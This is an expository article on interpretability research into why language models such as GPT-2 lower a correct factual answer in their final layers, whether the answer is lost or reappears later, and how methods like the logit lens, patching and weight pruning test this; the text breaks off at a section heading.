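# Whether suppressed answers in language models are deleted or return later in the output

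## A fact that loses the first word and appears a few words later

Given the words "The capital of France is", a language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary and writes one of them. GPT-2 models, which OpenAI released in 2019, often continue such prompts with a common word such as "the" or "not", even when the capital's name was the leading candidate earlier in the same computation. This late fall in the correct answer's score is usually called suppression. The term refers only to the measured fall, which doesn't establish whether the model has lost any information. In some cases, the capital's name appears a few words later.

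Arshavir Blackwell describes two such cases in *When Knowledge Battles Noise in GPT Models*, a lesson in an audio course. The first uses GPT-2 small and the prompt "The capital of Finland is". At layer 11 of 12, "Helsinki" is the most likely next word, with a probability of 46%. After layer 12, "the" is the most likely, and the model writes it. Blackwell reports the same rise and fall for "Paris" after "The capital of France is" and for "blue" after "The color of the sky is".

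The second case uses GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 48 layers. "Helsinki" reaches nearly 100% at layer 41, but the remaining layers lower it and "the" finishes slightly ahead. Blackwell then let the model continue past the first word on the France prompt, and it wrote "the city of Paris". He concludes that suppression acted "more like a detour than deletion", with the knowledge reaching the output by another route.

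### How GPT-2 gets from a prompt to a word

GPT-2 processes text as tokens, each of which can be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. A rare name can take several tokens, so studies of factual answers usually follow the first token of the correct answer, called the answer token. For the France prompt, the answer token is "Paris". A generic token is a common or hedging token, such as "the" or "not", that the model produces where the answer could have appeared.

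Each run of the model yields one token. The software around the model picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The words "the", "city", "of" and "Paris" therefore come from four separate runs, and the choice between "the" and "Paris" as the word directly after "is" depends only on the first.

Within a run, every token position carries a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL. The vector passes through the layers in order, and each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the same position and from earlier ones, never from later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that works on one position's vector alone. Both parts add their results to the vector and leave the rest of it in place, which is why researchers call the running vector the residual stream. If $h_t^{l}$ is the stream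 at position $t$ after layer $l$, then

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

where $a_t^{l}$ is what attention adds and $m_t^{l}$ is what the MLP adds.

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) studied how GPT-2 small recalls capital cities, using 225 prompts built from 15 templates and 15 countries. Two attention heads (each attention part has twelve, working in parallel) do most of the moving of the country's name from its own position to the last position of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. One of the two also turns some country names into capitals by itself. The MLP of the eleventh layer then adds a vector that shifts the stream away from the country ("France") and towards its capital ("Paris"). At that layer, the capital's probability passes the country's for the first time. Blackwell found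 "Helsinki" in the lead at the same layer.

After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into scores. It first normalizes the vector, which brings it to a standard scale, and then multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one number per token, the logit. A token's logit is high when the stream points in the same direction as the token's row. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. With $L$ for the last layer, $\mathrm{LN}$ for the normalization and $W_U$ for the unembedding:

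$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h^{L}), \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

The logit lens is the same calculation, done early. One takes the stream after some middle layer $l$ and applies the final normalization and the unembedding to it as if the model had stopped there:

$$z^{(l)} = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h^{l})$$

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020 in the blog post *interpreting GPT* and found that GPT-2's middle layers already give sensible guesses, which later layers refine. Blackwell's 46% for "Helsinki" is this kind of reading. An answer is decodable if a method can recover it from an internal state, but the model may not use it. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) caution in *PatchLens* that the lens does not show what the model relies on.

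Softmax makes the probabilities of all tokens sum to one, so a token's probability can fall even when its own logit hasn't changed. Suppose the vocabulary held only "Paris", with a logit of 10, and "the", with a logit of 9. "Paris" would have a probability of 73%. If the next layer raised "the" to 12 and left "Paris" at 10, the probability of "Paris" would drop to 12%. A layer can also lower the answer's logit directly, by adding a vector that points away from the answer's row in the unembedding. Blackwell quotes probabilities, which fall in both cases and so don't show which process occurred.

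At each layer, attention also computes two vectors from every position's stream: a key, which determines how strongly later positions draw on that position, and a value, which is the content they receive. The software usually caches these keys and values so that the next run doesn't have to compute them again. The position of "the", and every position after it, gets information about "France" and "is" through these keys and values.

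A layer computes its keys and values from the stream that enters it. What the last layer adds at the position of "is" therefore goes only to the unembedding, and it affects later positions only through the token it helps to select. In GPT-2 small, "Helsinki" ranked first at the end of layer 11 and fell in layer 12, so even layer 12 computed its keys and values from a stream in which "Helsinki" still ranked first.

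A lens only observes a model's internal states, so finding out what a state does requires changing it. Ablation switches a component off, or replaces its output with an average, to see what changes. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another. If copying a state from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" changes the output from "Rome" to "Paris", that state was enough to produce the difference. Attention knockout blocks one position from attending to another at chosen layers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used it to trace how a fact reaches the prediction.

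### Where a deleted fact would be missing from

"Deletion" can refer to three different places, and the evidence differs for each.

In GPT-2 small, the answer token loses its lead at the position where the model chooses its next word, but it keeps some of its score. This counts against even the narrowest claim of deletion, that the fact has gone from the final state of that one position, although the logit lens seems to show that it has. In the experiments of Lv and colleagues, the correct capital still had an output probability of 5.53% in GPT-2 small, whereas a blind draw from the vocabulary would give it 0.002%. In GPT-2 XL, by Blackwell's account, the word "the" only edges ahead of "Helsinki", so the name must still be close to the top. A sampler that draws at random from the probabilities would sometimes write it.

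A broader claim is that the fact is gone from everything that later positions can read. In GPT-2 small, the last layer cannot cause this, for the architectural reason just given. GPT-2 XL is more complicated because several late layers lower the answer. The very last layers compute their keys and values from a residual stream that has already changed, but the layers around the peak compute theirs before that change.

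The layer also matters, because information moves between positions at particular layers. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model from Google, a prompt that asked for the capital of Russia, and replaced the state at the word "Russia" with the corresponding state from a prompt about Japan. Replacing it at layers up to 21 changed the answer to "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, the answer stayed "Moscow", because later positions had already received the relevant information. A fact can therefore remain at a position where it no longer affects the output, and it can reach later positions before anything changes at the original one.

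The broadest claim is that the fact has gone from the weights, the numbers set during training and used in every run. Generating text does not change them, so GPT-2 XL has the same weights after it answers the Finland prompt with "the". Only further training or direct editing of the weights can remove a fact in this sense. Deliberate attempts to do this are called unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

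Blackwell's claim that the knowledge "wasn't erased" is certainly right about the weights, and it would have been right even if "Paris" had never appeared. The open question, which concerns the other two places, is whether the computation that favoured "Paris" after "is" contributed anything to the "Paris" that came three words later in the same output.

### Three readings of "the city of Paris"

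Blackwell interprets the answer's return, meaning its appearance later in the same output after a generic token, as the delayed success of a candidate that lost the first round. He borrows the idea from the Competition Model, a theory of language processing that the psycholinguist Elizabeth Bates proposed in the 1980s. In it, several interpretations of a sentence are active at once, grammar, word order and meaning each add weight to some of them, and the best supported one wins. Blackwell sees the factual answer and the generic token as competitors of this kind, and he compares the continuation to a person who cannot find a word and gets to it through associations. The account fits both of his observations, the high score in the late layers and the name at the end of the phrase. But it requires "the" and "Paris" to be rivals, so that writing one counts as a defeat for the other.

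All of these observations are compatible with the view that the answer is removed. The late layers turned a state that favoured "Helsinki" or "Paris" into one that favoured "the", so the answer was gone for the purpose of choosing that word. The model could have worked out the later "Paris" from scratch, since a city name is expected after "the city of", "France" is still in the prompt, and the weights still link France to Paris. The name's return therefore shows that the model can still produce it, but not that the state at "is" survived in any useful form. When the name does not return, removal is the simpler description of what happened.

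It is also possible that nothing worked against the fact. "The capital of France is" can correctly continue with "the city of Paris" as well as with "Paris". Suppose a model has learned the fact reliably, but only 30 of every 100 sentences that begin this way in its training text name the city at once, while the others continue with "the", "one of", "a" or "not". Training rewards a model for matching such frequencies, so the right probability for "Paris" as the next token would be about 30%, and a common word such as "the" could easily rank first. The score for "Paris" would then fall from its late-layer peak because the middle layers had represented the content of the sentence and the final layers corrected for its likely wording. The falling score would not mean that the fact was suppressed, and the model would need no detour to express it. The difficulty with this explanation is that "the"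 also begins many continuations that never name the capital.

A single output of "the city of Paris" is compatible with all three. Distinguishing between them requires examining many continuations or intervening on the states in between.

### How much the original observation can carry

The lesson is weak evidence for a general claim because it is a transcript of a few minutes of speech, with three prompts and no published data or code. Blackwell says that GPT-2 XL "often" finds an indirect route to the fact, but he gives only one example. He also draws on different runs, reporting detailed GPT-2 XL scores for Finland without a continuation beyond "the", and a continuation for France without GPT-2 XL scores. He does not say whether the model always took the most probable token or sampled at random. If it sampled, another run might have ended differently.

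According to the lesson, "Helsinki" reaches nearly 100% at layer 41 and stays there for about ten layers, but GPT-2 XL has only 48 layers. That leaves at most eight, counting layer 41, and the score is supposed to fall in the last of these. Perhaps layer 41 is near the end of the plateau rather than at its start, or one of the two figures is wrong. The general pattern of a high score that lasts for several layers and then declines does not depend on this, but the figures need to be measured again before they are reused.

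The evidence for the late drop is stronger than the evidence for the return. In May 2026, Upadhyay, an independent researcher in Dublin, published a forum post, *Found consistent internal activation patterns preceding hallucinations in GPT-2*, about running 20,000 factual prompts from seven areas of knowledge through GPT-2 small. The post accompanied HallScan, a tool for detecting the pattern, and a public dataset of the labelled prompts. In layers 10 and 11, the correct answer reached 18% for Paris, 35% for Berlin and 46% for Tokyo. In layer 12 it fell, and Upadhyay reports that this happened in every one of the 20,000 prompts. He gives the average layer of suppression as exactly 12.0, which in a 12-layer model is possible only if there were no exceptions.

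This is a week's work by one person, and the post describes the method too briefly to rule out that the perfect regularity comes partly from how HallScan counts a drop. Upadhyay also treats the resulting outputs as hallucinations, meaning false statements, but "the" on its own isn't a false statement. The post doesn't report what GPT-2 wrote after the first token, so it isn't evidence for or against a detour.

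Still, the drop occurs in the same layer for capitals and for everything else in seven categories, which suggests that GPT-2's last layer lowers the probability of leading candidates in general. If the model had learned a process aimed at particular facts, we would expect the drop for only some prompts, and probably at varying depths. Lv and colleagues found in their 225 prompts that the probability of the country's name, such as "France", falls along with that of the capital, even though the country is not the answer. This is consistent with a general effect, although they place the decline in the last two layers rather than the last one alone. The pattern is also unlikely to be a quirk of one small model, since *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that in all the models it examined, the final layers hold the highest density of neurons that lower the probability of tokens.

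## How the last layers lower the answer and raise common words

Lv and colleagues traced the late drop step by step in GPT-2 small. They followed the capital's name into the last position of the prompt, then through the layer that lowers it, and tried two ways of cancelling the drop. They count layers and heads from zero, so L9H8 is head 8 in the tenth of the twelve layers, and MLP10 is in the eleventh.

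### How the capital reaches the last position

To find the heads that matter, researchers replaced one head's output on a prompt such as "As we all know, the capital of France is" with its average over all 225 prompts. The average keeps what the prompts share but blurs which country is named. The capital's final score fell most when the replaced head was L9H8 or L10H0. The more strongly either head attends to the country's name, the further its output points towards that name's row in the unembedding (correlation 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0).

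Head L9H8 can turn some countries into their capitals by itself, even when its weights are applied to a country's raw embedding, the vector for the word before any layer has processed it. The head is inactive when the task is to name the developer of a product such as the iPhone, whereas L10H0 takes part in both tasks.

The contribution of MLP10 is harder to see. A logit lens applied to its output alone gives both "France" and "Paris" a probability of zero, because the output is almost perpendicular to both rows of the unembedding. Lv and colleagues therefore approximated each MLP's output as a weighted sum of what the layer's heads and the incoming stream supply, plus a constant vector:

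$$\tilde{m}^{l} = b^{l} + \sum_{h} w^{l,h} a^{l,h} + w^{l,r} h^{l-1}$$

Here $a^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$, $h^{l-1}$ is the stream that enters the layer, and a regression over the prompts finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b^{l}$. Replacing the real MLP outputs with these approximations barely changed the capital's average logit (13.08 in one version of the model, 13.15 in the other). MLP10's effect comes from its constant. Within the plane spanned by the rows for the country and the capital, this constant points close to the direction from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 would mean the same direction.

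### What the last layer adds

Most of the last layer's twelve heads attend to the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is. Interpretability researchers usually take this pattern to mean that a head is idle. Lv and colleagues checked what these heads pass on from that position. Some pass on "the", "a", "and", commas and full stops, and others pass on single letters or word fragments. On their account, the heads copy this material into the last position, where it dilutes the capital. The drop persisted whichever head they switched off, so no single head is responsible.

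The last MLP then goes further in the same direction. In the regression, most of the last layer's heads have positive weights, one as high as 1.55, while the incoming stream, which carries the capital, has a weight of 0.01. The MLP therefore reinforces what the heads have just brought in. Its constant vector also closely resembles what the authors call the average token:

$$\mathbb{E}[W_U] = \sum_{v} f_v\, W_U[v]$$

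In this formula, $W_U[v]$ is the unembedding row of token $v$, and $f_v$ is how often the token occurs in OpenWebText, a public collection of web text that stands in for GPT-2's training data. Common words dominate this average, so a push towards it raises "the" and similar tokens. The cosine similarity between the constant and the average is 0.933, and still 0.89 on prompts reworded in the form "France's capital is".

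The evidence for the MLP's part is less consistent than these two figures suggest. If the MLP moves the residual stream from the capital to the average token, its constant should point along the line between them. The alignment is strong in GPT-2 medium (0.976) and moderate in GPT-2 large (0.661), but relatively weak in GPT-2 small, the model analyzed in most detail. Lv and colleagues call this part of their explanation anecdotal because they lacked word frequencies for the training text of any model outside the GPT-2 family.

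### Cancelling the drop

Their two countermeasures act only on the last layer. The first masks the attention heads so that each position attends only to itself and the heads can no longer draw on the first token. This raised the capital's average probability after the layer's attention part from 13.41% to 31.68%, but the MLP then cut it by about half, to 15.51% at the output. Adding the second countermeasure, which subtracts the MLP's constant from the residual stream, raised the output probability to 25.93%, compared with 5.53% in the unmodified model.

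The mask stops the heads from reading the first token and all the other words in the prompt. The gain therefore shows that the last layer's attention lowers the capital's score, but not that the frequent words from the first position are the cause. Testing that would require removing only that contribution and leaving the rest of the attention in place. The subtraction is a cleaner test because it changes one known vector.

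The same two measures worked on the product-developer task and in OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta. In OPT, common words can also enter before the last layer. On a prompt about the capital of England, the constant of the MLP in the twenty-first of 24 layers aligns much more with the direction from "England" to "not" (cosine 0.778) than with the direction from "England" to "London" (0.1).

Unlike in GPT-2, the last-layer attention heads in Llama-2-7B, a later and larger model, raise the capital's score, and only the MLP lowers it. Just one of the 32 heads in that layer attends mostly to the first token, so the layer mostly lacks the source of frequent words that the GPT-2 explanation relies on. The base model gives the capital an average final probability of 29.11%, compared with 76.60% for the version that Meta trained further for conversation. Lv and colleagues suggest that conversational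 training weakens the drop because people who ask for a capital want its name, but they didn't test this.

### Why training would produce such a layer

Lv and colleagues call the drop an anti-overconfidence mechanism and attribute it to how training penalizes errors. For each token of the training text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so the penalty is large when the model confidently predicts a different one.

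Take again the imagined case in which 30 of every 100 sentences that begin "The capital of France is" name Paris at once. A model that gave "Paris" 99% and everything else 1% would pay an average penalty of

$$-0.3\ln 0.99 - 0.7\ln 0.01 \approx 3.23$$

With 30% for "Paris" and 70% for everything else, the penalty would be about 0.61, the lowest of any split between the two. If the middle layers make "Paris" nearly certain, a last layer that pulls the probabilities back towards ordinary word frequencies reduces the penalty.

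Nothing in this calculation involves doubt about the fact, although the word "overconfidence" suggests it. The 70 other sentences may all go on to name Paris. The constant vector is also evidence against doubt as the cause. It is the same for all 225 prompts, so the part of the drop that its subtraction cancels cannot depend on how well the model knows a particular capital, whereas a drop caused by doubt would be expected to be larger for capitals the model knows less well. The heads' contribution could vary in this way, but Lv and colleagues don't report it by country.

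The penalty explanation is plausible, but nobody in this line of work has checked it by watching the mechanism form during training. If it is correct, weakening the late layers' preference for common words should recover facts and make the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. An experiment on a different model bears on this prediction.

### Deleting part of a late weight matrix

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, changed the weights themselves. Their method, LASER, uses the fact that any matrix is a sum of simple pieces:

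$$W = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction of the input ($v_i$) and writes one direction of the output ($u_i$), with a strength given by the singular value $\sigma_i$. LASER keeps the strongest pieces of one chosen matrix and deletes the rest, without further training. Sharma and colleagues tested this across the layers of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, using CounterFact, a set of facts such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux.

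Heavy deletion in the attention matrices had little effect. In the MLPs, it did harm in the early layers but helped from about layer 20 onward. With the best choice of matrix, the share of questions on which GPT-J's most probable next token was the correct answer rose from 13.3% to 24.1%. When the setting was chosen on a fifth of the data, accuracy on the remaining four fifths still rose from 13.1% to 24.0%, so the gain doesn't come from fitting the setting to particular questions. Larger deletions added correct answers without losing the ones that smaller deletions had recovered.

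On the questions that LASER corrected, the unmodified GPT-J had mostly answered with "a", "the", "of" or another very common word. This is the same pattern as in the France prompt, but in a different model and across thousands of facts. The largest gains came on facts that rarely appear in GPT-J's training text. That text is public, so it could be searched for sentences that mention both the subject and the answer.

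Sharma and colleagues then did the reverse and kept only the weak pieces. The model produced either frequent words or wrong answers of the right kind, such as the wrong language when asked for a language. They conjecture that a full matrix encodes several conflicting answers, which combine into a generic token as a sort of average. Lv and colleagues instead attribute the common word to a constant push towards frequent tokens, which doesn't require conflicting answers. The output of the weak pieces fits both explanations, since it includes wrong answers as well as words like "the" and "of".

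The LASER results also support the prediction about ordinary text. Deleting pieces of the MLPs' input matrices raised perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 4.8 to 5.0, and deleting pieces of their output matrices raised it to 4.9. The deleted pieces were therefore of some use, presumably in part for predicting "the" where "the" comes next.

GPT-J is an unusually favourable case, since Llama-2 improved only from 35.6% to 37.6% on CounterFact. Even GPT-J still got about three quarters of the questions wrong after the edit, and the experiment gives no evidence that the correct answers to those questions were present but outweighed. The score also counts only the first token. If the unedited GPT-J would have written "the" and then the right name, its answer was marked wrong, and LASER was credited with a correction when the edited model gave the name first, although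 the model would have stated the fact either way.

### Neurons that lower scores

The MLPs in both experiments consist of thousands of neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the stream with a strength that depends on the input. Some neurons raise the scores of a group of related tokens, and others lower them. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* calls these prediction neurons and suppression neurons, and counts both at each depth in the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi model families. Prediction neurons become common after the halfway point. Near the end their number falls, and suppression neurons outnumber them.

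*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* concludes that the last stage generally increases confidence rather than tempering it. The paper describes this stage as sharpening the distribution over next tokens by removing features that are no longer needed and only add noise. Its measurements come from a million tokens of varied text, where most predictions have nothing to do with capitals.

The two descriptions are compatible because confidence in an answer is different from confidence in the next token. If the last layer moves most of the probability from "Paris" to "the", the model becomes less confident about Paris, but the overall distribution may stay as sharp as before. How much probability the answer to a factual prompt loses depends on whether that answer is the word that usually comes next.

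*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes two kinds of neurons that adjust the output without targeting a particular group of words. Entropy neurons write mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so they have almost no direct effect on any token. But they lengthen the stream's vector, so the final normalization scales the whole vector down more and all logits shrink together. In a vocabulary of two tokens, with "Paris" at 10 and "the" at 9, halving both logits lowers the probability of "Paris" from 73% to 62%.

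However, shrinking all logits by the same factor cannot change their order, so an entropy neuron can lower the probability of "Paris" but cannot by itself move "the" into first place.

Token-frequency neurons can change which token ranks first. They shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which moves the prediction towards or away from plain word frequencies. Suppose "the" is 1,000 times as frequent as "Paris". The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so a shift with a strength of 0.2 raises the logit of "the" by about 1.4 relative to that of "Paris", enough to overturn a lead of 1. The average-token push that Lv and colleagues found in GPT-2's last MLP has much the same effect, and neither adjustment requires any information about France.

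### Suppression on instruction

A model can also suppress an answer because it was instructed to, and the internal mechanism then appears to differ. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told the chat versions of Llama-2 to complete a factual statement truthfully but forbade them to use the correct answer. The models often gave a wrong answer instead. The researchers divided Llama-2 into more than a thousand components and ranked them by how much each helped to suppress the forbidden word. About 35 were enough to reproduce the full effect. These components worked in varied ways, and many relied on crude rules that an adversarial prompt could exploit.

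This kind of suppression targets the word the instruction names, and it doesn't occur when the same prompt lacks the instruction. In GPT-2, by contrast, the country's average probability falls along with the capital's, and part of the push is one fixed vector. The word "suppressed" therefore fits the forbidden facts in its ordinary sense, but for the France prompt it describes the outcome and wrongly suggests that the mechanism has a purpose.

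### Whether newer models do the same

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest recent claim of late suppression. It tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families on counting how often a letter appears in a word, which even strong models have been known to get wrong. The prompts were sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Most models scored close to the 33% that guessing would give. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", and Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

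The count was nevertheless decodable. A linear classifier trained on the state at the word's last token recovered it with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. To see where the correct count lost out, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{given answer}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads by 9 and the last MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP produced nearly all of the effect, widening the gap by about 7.5 points, while the last layer's heads added 0.2. This matches Lv and colleagues' finding that the last MLP in Llama-2 lowered the answer and the heads did not contribute. Models with seven to nine billion parameters and versions trained to follow instructions showed much the same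 pattern.

The way the gap is measured weakens this evidence. Datta and colleagues computed it only on prompts that the model got wrong. On those prompts the wrong count must lead at the output, so the gap must end above zero, and it starts near zero in layers where neither number has much probability. Some rise is therefore guaranteed, and it will come late in any model whose answer forms in the late layers. The gap also widens when the wrong answer gains, even if the correct one does not fall. An intervention gives some independent support. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying one late attention head's output from a run with the correct answer into another run made the result worse. But the classifier was also less accurate at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so the model may have failed partly because information about the count never fully reached that token.

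Unlike the France case, where the sentence can still reach Paris after "the", these errors give the reader a false answer. Once the model has written "1", no grammatical continuation turns it into the right answer.

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) is relevant to this question more for its title than for its results. Marín wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, each with one correct and one incorrect single-token answer. The model processed each question twice, once with each answer already attached. In the middle layers, the two runs moved almost equally far from the state for the bare question, but in increasingly different directions. In the late layers of the run with the wrong answer, the logit lens favoured the wrong token over the correct one by a factor of about 11.5 in Llama-2 13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B.

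This could mean that the late layers react to an error, or only that the state reflects the word the experimenter put there. Marín acknowledges both readings and notes that only a further run with an unrelated word attached could distinguish them. The revised version of July 2026 finds the pattern in six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. A seventh, Qwen2 1.5B, does not show it. The cause is probably its tokenizer rather than its size, because the tokenizer splits some of the answers into several pieces, which made the measurement read the wrong position.

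Marín looked for a cause by copying the state of a single layer from the correct run into the incorrect one. This did not reliably restore the correct token at any depth in either of the two models where the test worked properly. If the late preference in these models comes from one place, as the drop in GPT-2 small largely does, Marín's test did not locate it.

The broadest comparison between models comes from a test of DoLa, a method that is supposed to make models more factual. DoLa scores each token by how much its probability has grown between an earlier layer and the output:

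$$F(v) = \log \frac{q_L(v)}{q_P(v)}$$

Here $q_L$ is the distribution at the last layer and $q_P$ is the logit-lens distribution at the chosen earlier layer. The method assumes that factual answers gain probability gradually towards the last layer. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. It stayed the same in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, and fell from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B.

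The logit lens suggested why. In several of these models, correct and incorrect answers both had very low probabilities for most of the computation, then jumped at the same late layer. The correct answer did not lead over a long run of layers, as Blackwell says it does in GPT-2 XL. Gemma 2 9B was even more unusual, because some token already had a probability of almost 100% in the early layers. Da Silva and colleagues found nothing in the models' architecture or training stages that explained the differences.

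Their prompts contained six worked examples. The last-layer drop is also smaller in GPT-2 with such prompts, so the results don't contradict those of Lv and colleagues. But a model in which the answer appears only at the very end has no earlier peak to drop from, so the results do count against calling the drop "universal", as Lv and colleagues did after studying GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2.

### What the restored probability says about the state

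The rise from 5.53% to 25.93% in GPT-2 small came from two countermeasures that act only in the last layer, so they leave the first eleven layers' computations unchanged. With the mask in place, no head in the last layer can fetch anything from the country's position. The constant that Lv and colleagues subtract is the same for France and Japan, so removing it cannot supply the name of either capital. The information that singled out "Paris" must therefore have been in the residual stream before the last layer, at the position where the model predicts the answer, and the last layer's additions outweighed it without erasing it.

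This rules out removal in the narrowest sense, at the position and in the model tested. But the repair is partial. The capital's probability averages about 26%, so another token may still rank first on many prompts. Lv and colleagues don't report how often GPT-2 would now write the capital.

LASER provides less evidence about the position, because an edited matrix affects every token and every later layer, but more about the weights. The answers that GPT-J gained must have been in the weights that remained. Deleting parts of a matrix adds no facts to a model, and a single choice of layer and strength, made on separate questions, could not have supplied thousands of answers.

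Datta and colleagues did not test a fix for letter counting, so it is still unknown whether cancelling the last layers' contribution in Qwen or Llama would produce the right number or only a less confident "1".

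## Whether the common word is a rival of the answer or its beginning

GPT-2's last layers make "Paris" less likely and "the" more likely directly after "is", so the two tokens compete for that position, but they need not be competing answers. The more modest interpretation is that nothing suppressed the fact, and "the" only reflects how such sentences usually continue.

Other continuations besides the one Blackwell reports also fit this reading. "The capital of France is" can be followed by "the largest city in the country", "a popular place for weddings" or "not on the coast". People who start a sentence this way on a website probably take the city's name for granted and want to say something else about it.

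### Adding up the continuations

The deflationary reading concerns whole continuations, so it needs a measure that covers more than one token. Let $x$ be the prompt, $A$ the answer token and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ the next $n$ tokens. The chance that the answer appears among them is

$$P_n(A\mid x)=\sum_{\substack{y_1,\dots,y_n\\ A\in\{y_1,\dots,y_n\}}}\ \prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Each product is the probability of one particular continuation, and the sum runs over all continuations that contain the answer. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about $3\times10^{23}$ continuations of five tokens, so in practice one would sample a few thousand and count. Grouping them by their first token $w$ gives a more useful form:

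$$P_n(A\mid x)=p(A\mid x)+\sum_{w\neq A}p(w\mid x)\,P_{n-1}(A\mid x,w)$$

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a model that continues "The capital of Finland is".

| First token | Probability | Chance that "Helsinki" follows within four more tokens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Helsinki" | 12% | already there | 12.0% |
| "the" | 50% | 80% | 40.0% |
| "a" | 18% | 40% | 7.2% |
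| "not" | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| all others | 12% | 25% | 3.0% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **63.0%** |

"Helsinki" has less than a quarter of the probability of "the" as the first token, yet it appears within five tokens in 63% of outputs. If a second model had the same first-token probabilities, but "Helsinki" followed "the" in only 10% of cases instead of 80%, that share would drop to 28%. Measurements of the late drop record only first-token probabilities, so they can't distinguish the two models.

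The sum counts every appearance of the answer, even in a false statement such as "The capital of Finland is not Helsinki." The window also has to be short, because a hundred words about Finland will probably mention Helsinki whatever the prompt.

### Different wordings of one answer

The idea that a correct answer can lose probability to other correct answers is older than the work on late layers. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) studied how GPT-2 and GPT-3 choose between listed options. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so "bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed, gets much of it. A bad option such as "puddle" can then get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath". Similarly, when asked for the most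 populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one.

Their remedy is to divide each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt from the same domain:

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

For a prompt like "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is just "because". With this correction, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, but fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easier set of science questions. On the France prompt, the same division would penalize "the", which is likely after almost any "is", and favour "Paris", which is unlikely unless the preceding text points to it. Lv and colleagues made a comparable correction inside GPT-2 by subtracting the constant that the last MLP adds for every country.

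Holtzman and colleagues tested whether competition was the cause by reversing the questions in one dataset. They compared how likely "the bar closed" was after "it was crowded" and after "it was 3 AM", rather than how likely each reason was after "the bar closed". This version scores only one string, so different wordings can't take probability from each other. They conclude that competition is the main reason plain probability scoring does poorly. Their figures support this only partly, since plain scoring improved in just four of the eight models and fell from 85.2% to 83.6% in the largest. They suggest that the reversed sentences read less naturally.

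The France prompt isn't a standard case of surface form competition, because "the" is not a synonym of "Paris". But "Paris" and "the city of Paris" are two wordings of the same answer that start with different tokens. Holtzman and colleagues end with the untested hypothesis that such competition makes models produce overly generic text when they are uncertain. For example, if ten city names had 6% each, "the" could be the most likely token at 20%, even though the names had 60% in total.

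In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues worked out when competition can change a result at all. Let $\hat y$ be the leading option and $y_2$ the runner-up. Unlisted wordings cannot have affected the choice if

$$1-\sum_{\ell}P(\ell\mid x)<P(\hat y\mid x)-P(y_2\mid x)$$

where the sum runs over the listed options $\ell$. If "whirlpool bath" has 55% and "puddle" has 35%, only 10% lies elsewhere. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach just 45%. In the invented Finland example, by contrast, 88% lies on tokens other than "Helsinki", so a comparison with "Stockholm" at the first token could easily mislead.

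Wiegreffe and colleagues then reduced the competition by listing lettered options in the prompt and adding one solved example. This raised the options' share of the probability to nearly 100% in all six models tested, but accuracy did not always improve. OPT 30B and one of the GPT-3 models were most accurate with the prompts that left the least probability on the options. So competition between wordings can hide a right answer, but removing it doesn't necessarily make the right answer the most probable.

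### How the format of the prompt changes the first word

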